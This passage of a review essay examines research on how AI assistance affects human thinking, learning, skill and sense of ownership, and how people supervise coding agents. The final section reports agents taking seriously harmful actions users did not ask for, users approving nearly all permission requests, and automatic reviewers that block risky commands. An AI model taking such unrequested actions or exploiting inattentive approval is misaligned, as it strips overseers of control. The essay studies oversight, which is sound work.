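
But even with money at stake and feedback showing that some of the AI's answers were wrong, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. This may be partly because they had only seven puzzles in which to learn that the AI was unreliable. The experiment also combined the reward with the feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get immediate feedback. The analyst who briefs the flood-barrier committee may wait years to find out whether a recommendation was wrong.

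An observer can't tell from a single case whether a user is delegating or accepting an answer uncritically, because the difference depends partly on whether she would have noticed if her grounds for trusting the tool had disappeared.

### Clicks when a summary appears

People in experiments know they are being studied, and they often work on tasks they didn't choose. Browsing records show what people do with their own questions. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, combined such records with random assignment. Their 1,065 American participants used a browser extension for two weeks. For some, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to hide the gap. Others saw Google as usual.

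When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose browser extension hid it. Searches by people who saw the summary were also 33% more likely to end without any click. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, so the summaries very likely caused the difference.

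A better-known study has a more representative sample but a weaker design. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary 18% of the time:

| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
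| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. One real difficulty is that summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when the clocks change might click on nothing even without a summary, because the ordinary results already show the answer. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some pages may have differed from what people saw in March.

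*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the same data that controls for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. People still clicked less often when a summary appeared, but the size of the gap depended on the search. In the researchers' model, a summary was associated with about 48% lower odds of a click for a plain one-word search and about 30% lower odds for a ten-word search with a noun and a verb. They do not claim that summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen's experiment makes a causal effect much more credible, though its participants used desktop computers and came from an online panel of paid survey-takers.

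Clicks are an imperfect measure of mental engagement, though. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes saves time by letting AI find the answer instead of clicking a link. These studies did not measure whether people understood what they read or needed to understand it.

Two details suggest that efficiency isn't the whole explanation. First, Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied with their searches when the extension hid the summaries, and found information just as easy to get. The summaries helped so little that people didn't notice the loss, at least over two weeks. Second, hardly anyone opens the sources. *The Rise of AI Search* cites a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results made people trust them significantly more, even when the references were wrong or invented. Links meant to help people check an answer may therefore discourage checking,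 if people treat them as a sign that the answer is sound.

### What people report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, and collected more than 900 examples of how they used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Many said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to adapting the AI's answers to their needs.

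Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 students and found that those who trusted generative AI and routinely used it reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking in their coursework.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) uses software engineering students' own accounts to show how this can happen. One student began using AI for the database and server code, the parts of a project that were new to them. The AI started "changing a ton of things at once", and the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. The AI never produced working software. The student had relied on it most for the parts they were least able to judge, and the study describes this kind of reliance as self-reinforcing.

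These accounts are useful for suggesting what might be happening, but correlations between survey answers cannot show that AI made people think less. Students who already dislike a course may use AI more. Workers may feel confident in AI because they use it for tasks it does well, such as polishing a routine email, and these tasks need little critical thinking with or without AI. Those workers could accurately report both high confidence in AI and little critical thinking without there being a problem.

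People also judge their own mental effort poorly. A task that goes smoothly can feel as if it required little thought, even if the person caught every mistake. People can overestimate their effort too. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported large increases in cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. If the study had used only a questionnaire, its results would have seemed to favor AI.

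The whole of this young field shares this weakness. Of the 584 empirical papers in the review by Žnidarič and colleagues, only 21 concern AI, and these rely overwhelmingly on self-reports. Žnidarič and colleagues selected papers about negative effects, so their review shows which harms researchers have proposed or documented, but not whether AI does more harm than good.

### Brain activity during essay writing

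Brain recordings seem to avoid the problem of self-reports. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while 54 people wrote short essays in sessions over four months. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another a search engine, and the third neither. The main measure was connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another.

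In an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues, brain connectivity was lowest in the group that used ChatGPT and highest in the group that used no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The researchers proposed that AI users build up a "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens their thinking later.

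The most obvious problem is the sample size. *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (2026), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to such concerns, describes the sample as too small to support conclusions. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues also questioned the EEG methods and the reproducibility of the analysis, and pointed out inconsistencies in the paper's reporting of its results. EEG connectivity studies compare many pairs of electrodes at several frequencies, so they can easily find some differences by chance unless the statistics account for the number of comparisons.

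Even if the difference is real, lower connectivity does not necessarily mean harm, because the groups were doing different tasks. Composing an essay involves recalling facts, planning an argument and holding half-finished sentences in mind, and someone who reads and edits generated text does less of all three. A similar difference would probably appear between people doing long division on paper and people using a calculator, and it would not show that calculators damage the brain. More activity is not always better either. Skilled people can need less of it than beginners for the same task, and someone who is confused may be working very hard. To show a lasting deficit, researchers would have to compare how well people do without the tool afterwards, and 18 returning participants are too few to settle that.

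The quotation results are better evidence about passive use than the connectivity results. Someone who cannot recall a single sentence of an essay under her name probably did little work on its content. That fits Melumad and Yun's finding that people who learned from summaries felt less ownership of their advice. But the participants did not know before the first session that anyone would ask them for a quotation, and most writers don't need to recite their work. Whether it matters that they can't remember the text depends on why they were writing.

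### Are summaries as harmless as control-room research suggests?

Summaries analyse information but leave the decision to the user. Based on the meta-analysis of control-room and simulator experiments, they should therefore be fairly safe, though the evidence for this is thin.

Melumad and Yun's results suggest that automating analysis can reduce learning even when people still make the decision themselves. Participants who read a summary put less thought into their advice than those who received the same facts in another format. Automating the analysis did harm because participants would have learned from doing it themselves. A beginner reading a summary about vegetables lacks the background knowledge that an experienced operator brings to a clearer display of an industrial plant.

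The control-room experiments measured slow or mistaken responses after the automation failed, while Melumad and Yun measured the quality of advice when the AI was working normally. Their results therefore don't show whether readers of a faulty summary would miss the fault. Shaw and Nave did test faulty output, but their AI supplied a complete answer to each puzzle, which is closer to a recommendation than to a summary.

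Summaries also keep less of the original information in view than control-room displays do. An operator with an analytical display can usually still see the original readings beside it. A summary's sources are a click away, and the browsing data show that few people open them. The analyst with 40 documents could open the surveys whenever she likes, but if she behaves like most search users, she won't, and a summary that leaves out the dry year will determine her conclusion as much as a recommendation would.

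In ordinary language, the line between analysis and choice is blurred. A summary of how to start a vegetable garden is full of advice, and a summary of the flood-barrier documents that opens with the northern site's advantages already partly recommends that site. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving people the same documents as links, as a neutral summary, or as a summary with a recommendation, planting the same error in each, and counting how many people find it. None of these studies made that comparison. For now, the best-supported view is that summaries work well for people who need a fact but poorly for people who need to understand the subject.

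## Skill, persistence and ownership after using AI

People who accept finished answers from AI may do well while they have the tool, so any harm to their abilities may go unnoticed until they lose access to it. To measure any such harm, researchers give people AI for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. They have done this with schoolchildren, programmers and online volunteers, and have followed doctors through similar changes in access in ordinary clinics.

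### Why producing an answer teaches more than reading one

The classic experiments are in *The Generation Effect* (1978), by the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf. Their participants learned pairs of related words. Some people read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to come up with the synonym themselves. People remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had only read. This happened in tests of both recognition and recall, even when everyone had the same time for each pair. A common explanation is that people who have to produce "fast" must search their memory by meaning, which readers can skip, and that this search makes the word easier to find again.

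The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork describe "desirable difficulties", which slow people down during practice but help them remember. Examples include spreading practice over several days and testing oneself instead of rereading. How well someone does during practice is therefore a poor guide to how much they are learning.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Slamecka and Graf's participants could nearly always find the missing word, but a beginner who doesn't know how to start a problem may learn more from an explanation than from another half-hour of being stuck. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people, in which those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. So AI is likely to harm learning mainly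 when it replaces work the learner could have done herself.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, which progressed from one-step calculations such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step ones. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The control group worked alone. Anyone in either group who made a mistake saw the correct solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems by themselves. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

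The second trial repeated this with a better control group, and the third replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each trial took about 15 minutes in total. While the assistant was available, people who had it solved more of the fraction problems. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, they did worse:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
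|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in solving were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and the gaps in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42. All were statistically significant except the gap in skipping in the second trial.

The first trial probably overstates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak performers remained in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone with three easy problems to be done without AI, and lost about 12% of each group. The gap in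 solve rates fell from 17 points to 6. Other details changed between the trials, but 6 points is the better estimate for fractions.

The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on performance, since the largest trial found no clear difference in skipping. It is also hard to interpret, because participants could skip problems without penalty, and someone who has just lost an assistant may not feel like doing fractions. Skipping for that reason is a real drop in effort, but it may be closer to annoyance than to a reduced ability to persevere. The control group in the second trial also lost a sidebar before the last three problems, but their sidebar contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had less reason to miss it.

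Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, which makes working alone feel harder than before. They also miss the chance to learn what they can do by themselves, and so may give up on problems they could have solved. Lost practice is a simpler explanation for the lower scores. The control group practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while someone who copied every answer practised on almost none. The trials had no third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated, which would have shown whether using AI is worse than not practising.

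### Asking for answers or asking for hints

After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it. Most had asked for answers:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solved alone at the end | Change from the easy first problems | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
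| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, so the harm seems to come from asking for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be causal. In the table, people who ignored the AI had a solve rate 12 points higher on the final problems than the control group, even though both groups worked alone. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy problems could not detect. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated.

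### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics lessons

An experiment that assigns people to different kinds of AI avoids this problem. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran one in a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal publication 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers.

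GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, and GPT Tutor both improved students' results during practice. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch".

This is stronger evidence than the survey of hint-seekers because the students did not choose their tool. It still doesn't isolate the effect of hints, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input and may have given better explanations. Removing the harm also doesn't mean that students learned more than they would have from a textbook.

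The trial took place in autumn 2023 with GPT-4, which is more than three years old and far weaker at mathematics than the models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a chatbot with better answers would teach better, because their assistant had the correct solution to every problem and people still did worse afterwards. A more accurate chatbot gives students better explanations if they ask for them, but it also makes copying more rewarding.

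### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job face a similar choice, often under time pressure. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

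The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all the programmers with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the concepts the quiz tested. These errors look like a desirable difficulty. The result is also awkward for employers, because people who supervise AI-written code need to be good at debugging.

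Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
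| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These scores average about 51%, which implies that the programmers without AI scored about 66%. People who used AI to understand the code therefore roughly matched or beat those without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts also finished slightly faster than the programmers without AI, who averaged 23 minutes.

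The highest average comes from only two people, so one strong programmer could account for much of it. As in the fractions trial, people chose how to use the AI, so more curious programmers may simply have chosen the better patterns. Still, the comparison between the patterns fits the definition of engagement as mental work on the content. The two people with the highest average let the AI write their code, as did the four who averaged 39%, but the two then asked it questions about the code. Programmers who made the physical effort of retyping the AI's code did not do notably better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

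The programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the results either. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Shen and Tamkin's early pilots also ran into a problem that all online studies of this kind face. In two pilots on another recruitment platform, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking participants not to use AI, so some may have secretly used it on the final problems. That could have made the measured harm too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

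### Do experienced doctors lose skills?

The students and programmers failed to learn something new. The best-known evidence on people losing a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after,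 a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. Sánchez points out that a general trend, a change in the kind of patients or the season could also explain the drop. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would reduce the number of adenomas, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would increase it. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

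A newer study from Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
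|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but showed no clear benefit or harm once it was gone. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. They also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

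Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who alternates may get used to waiting for the machine to mark a polyp and search less carefully on days without it, then recover once she knows that no marks are coming. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word for the Polish result, which reflects a habit of attention that fades. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. Unlike the Polish measure, the Norwegian one also leaves out small growths, which a less attentive doctor might be the most likely to miss.

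One colonoscopy study found a worrying sign that using AI may have made doctors worse, but a second study with a different design did not confirm it. The evidence is therefore weaker than the headlines probably suggest.

### Can short trials show lasting harm?

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour. Someone who misses ten minutes of practice with fractions can presumably make up for it with another ten minutes later.

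A few longer studies have produced mixed results. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes another study involving Hamsa Bastani, in which people learned a strategy game and some could use AI whenever they wanted. These learners fell behind, and they were still behind when tested weeks after the training. They knew that relying on the AI would not help them beat human opponents later, but they still used it in difficult positions. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer use of generative AI in the studies it combined. If harm steadily built up, longer use should produce worse results, although combining very different courses could hide such a trend.

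Repeated use could still have a large effect even if each session does no lasting damage. The trainee analyst who never compares two surveys herself does not develop the skill she would otherwise have built over the years. A short trial is reasonably good evidence for this kind of harm because it shows that people learn less in a session when they receive answers. Extending that result to the trainee assumes that she keeps asking for answers and gets no practice elsewhere. Short trials are poor evidence that an expert will forget what she already knows, and the colonoscopy studies do not settle whether this happens.

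### The calculator objection

Even a lasting loss may be harmless if people no longer need the skill. Calculators are the usual example, but Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies and found that students who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold average students back in basic skills.

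Liu and colleagues reply that children need to master fractions and reading before they can learn algebra or reason critically about a text, even though these may look like tasks to delegate. This is a good reply for children, and it fits the exception for fourth grade. It is less convincing for the adults in the trials, most of whom will never need to divide fractions by hand. For them, fractions matter only as a stand-in for harder problems that they would want to be able to think through themselves.

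Shen and Tamkin accept part of the objection in the design of their quiz. They left out questions that required writing code, because a programmer can quickly correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. Instead, they tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to judge AI-written code. If AI becomes reliable enough at checking its own code, most programmers may need these skills less too, though some will still have to check the AI.

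In the Polish clinics, the doctors worked without AI on some days because of a trial. A clinic that always uses AI would still have reason to care how well its doctors do alone, because the AI only marks suspicious spots, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a doctor's detection rate without AI fell by 6 points and this decline carried over to examinations with AI, most of that gain would disappear. A skill can therefore remain useful even when a tool is always available, if the tool adds to what the person does.

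A calculator also does less of the task than an AI assistant. Its user still has to decide which numbers to divide, but someone who gives an assistant the whole problem and gets back the answer can skip that decision. Most people need to be able to make such decisions in some part of their lives.

### Ownership and meaning

The calculator objection is about ability, so it mostly doesn't address the harm to authorship. A manager who pastes in an AI-written message may still write as well as before, but feel that the message isn't really hers.

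Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, researchers at the University of Southern California and Penn State, tested this in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task like those in their jobs. The researchers assigned some to write without AI, some to work with it, and some to copy and paste its output. Everyone then did a second task without AI. Penn State gives the number of participants as about 270, while the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, gives 269 for the experiment and 270 for a separate follow-up survey.

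After the first task, people who had copied AI text felt nearly 20% less ownership of their work than people who had written by hand. They also found it nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such tasks without AI. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. People who wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it felt much the same about their work as those who wrote by hand.

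When everyone wrote without AI, the advantage reversed. Those who had copied earlier were 21% less satisfied with their second text than those who had written both texts themselves, and their lower confidence and sense of meaning persisted. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that easy answers change what people compare their own efforts with. For example, writing a memo may feel worse just after watching AI produce one in seconds.

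The experiment lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so "persisted" here means lasting through one more task. The drop in ownership is less surprising than it sounds, because people who paste a text on a researcher's instructions are right to feel that they didn't write it and it isn't theirs. The loss of confidence is harder to dismiss, because it concerned work they would do themselves, and copying one text gave them no evidence that they had become worse at writing. People who doubt their ability also have more reason to paste the next text.

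Feelings of meaning and ownership seem to depend on the job as well as the tool. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that using AI reduced both among 408 participants, but that high job satisfaction weakened the effect. People who like their jobs may get enough meaning from the rest of their work that handing over one task matters little to them.

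## Supervising AI agents that do the whole task

Someone who pastes AI-written text into a message still handles the text, but an agent can remove that step. If the analyst asks an agent to brief the committee on the flood barrier, it could open the 40 documents, compare the costs, write the memo and file it, and she might see only a message that the work is done. She still has to specify the task, approve some steps and accept the result. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where programmers adopted agents early and researchers can test whether the finished work is correct.

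### From doing the work to approving it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions by the agent.

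People who use agents are not passive merely because they write no code, since deciding what a program should do is mental work on the content. Approvals are harder to interpret as a sign of engagement. An agent that needs permission for each command is at level 5 of the ten-level scale, and the user has to click to approve the command but can do so without reading it.

Even users who approve requests carefully may do little work on the content. A permission request usually concerns whether an action, such as deleting a folder, is safe. The analyst could review an agent's requests to open each of the 40 files, correctly approve them all, and still know nothing about the surveys.

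### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission requests may stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they are inattentive, since a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

A test with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests.

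Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic reviewer, a program that checks each action and blocks risky ones. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

The company used these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default in August 2026. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The drop over a session fits the vigilance experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who clicked through requests fastest may have been the most likely to reach the fiftieth.

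Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But nobody assigned users to either mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission requests. Some of these rejections may just be requests for small changes. Still, a plan describes what the user will get, and she may be the only person who knows whether it is what she wants. Permission requests are often technical and nearly always harmless, so checking any single one has little benefit.

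This suggests asking people less often, and about things they are better placed to judge. The coding-tool company Cursor also uses an automatic reviewer, which blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find a safer alternative by itself, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. As Feng and colleagues argue, how independently an agent works is a design decision, and here companies changed it for many users by changing a default setting.

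### Hidden defects in code that looks fine

Users can also fail at the last step, when they decide whether to accept the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began their study, *Looks Fine to Me*, by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

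Some interviewees stayed busy without thinking about the content. One described long exchanges made up mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic skills in Python, a programming language, six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. Each person got two tasks of each kind:

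- The agent's code was correct and passed the supplied tests.
- The code had a hidden defect but still passed the tests.
- The code had a visible defect. It failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem.

According to the instructions, the tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the hidden defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

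Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The share ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refund defect, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

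- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running extra tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they actually find and fix the defect.

Participants could have a lot of the first two and still lack the third. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of these checks could not have found the defect:

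| How far participants got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code, accounted for the most missed defects. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

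How much participants typed was a poor guide to how well they supervised the agent. They spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but that time includes fixing the defect, so it doesn't necessarily mean that slower checking works better.

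The participants may have had little reason to check thoroughly. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a high-stakes task more. The confidence ratings are more worrying than the missed defects, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be unsure whether the code is right.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Many participants said that a visible failure made them more suspicious of the agent. When a task with a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo this.

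The 11 cases came from only six people, and two more successes would have raised the figure from 9% to 27%. The difference was statistically significant both before and after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive.

Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed the hidden defect in about 39% of cases when it came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate after a correct task should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%. Either one success made people much less careful than they had been at the start, or, as seems more likely, the six people did unusually badly for some other reason.

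Feedback on how their solutions had done may have helped participants more. The researchers gave it after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

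### Do experienced users intervene better?

Experienced users of agents approve fewer steps individually. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop.)

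Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder emphasised instead that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

Neither figure measures whether people intervene *better*. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help, so these had little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each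 action. To find out who intervenes better, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and fixing hidden defects. Programmers who were more skilled in Python did fix more of them. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

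Anthropic's 400,000 sessions show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% still ended in a verified success when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with only 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, not of programming in general, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce.

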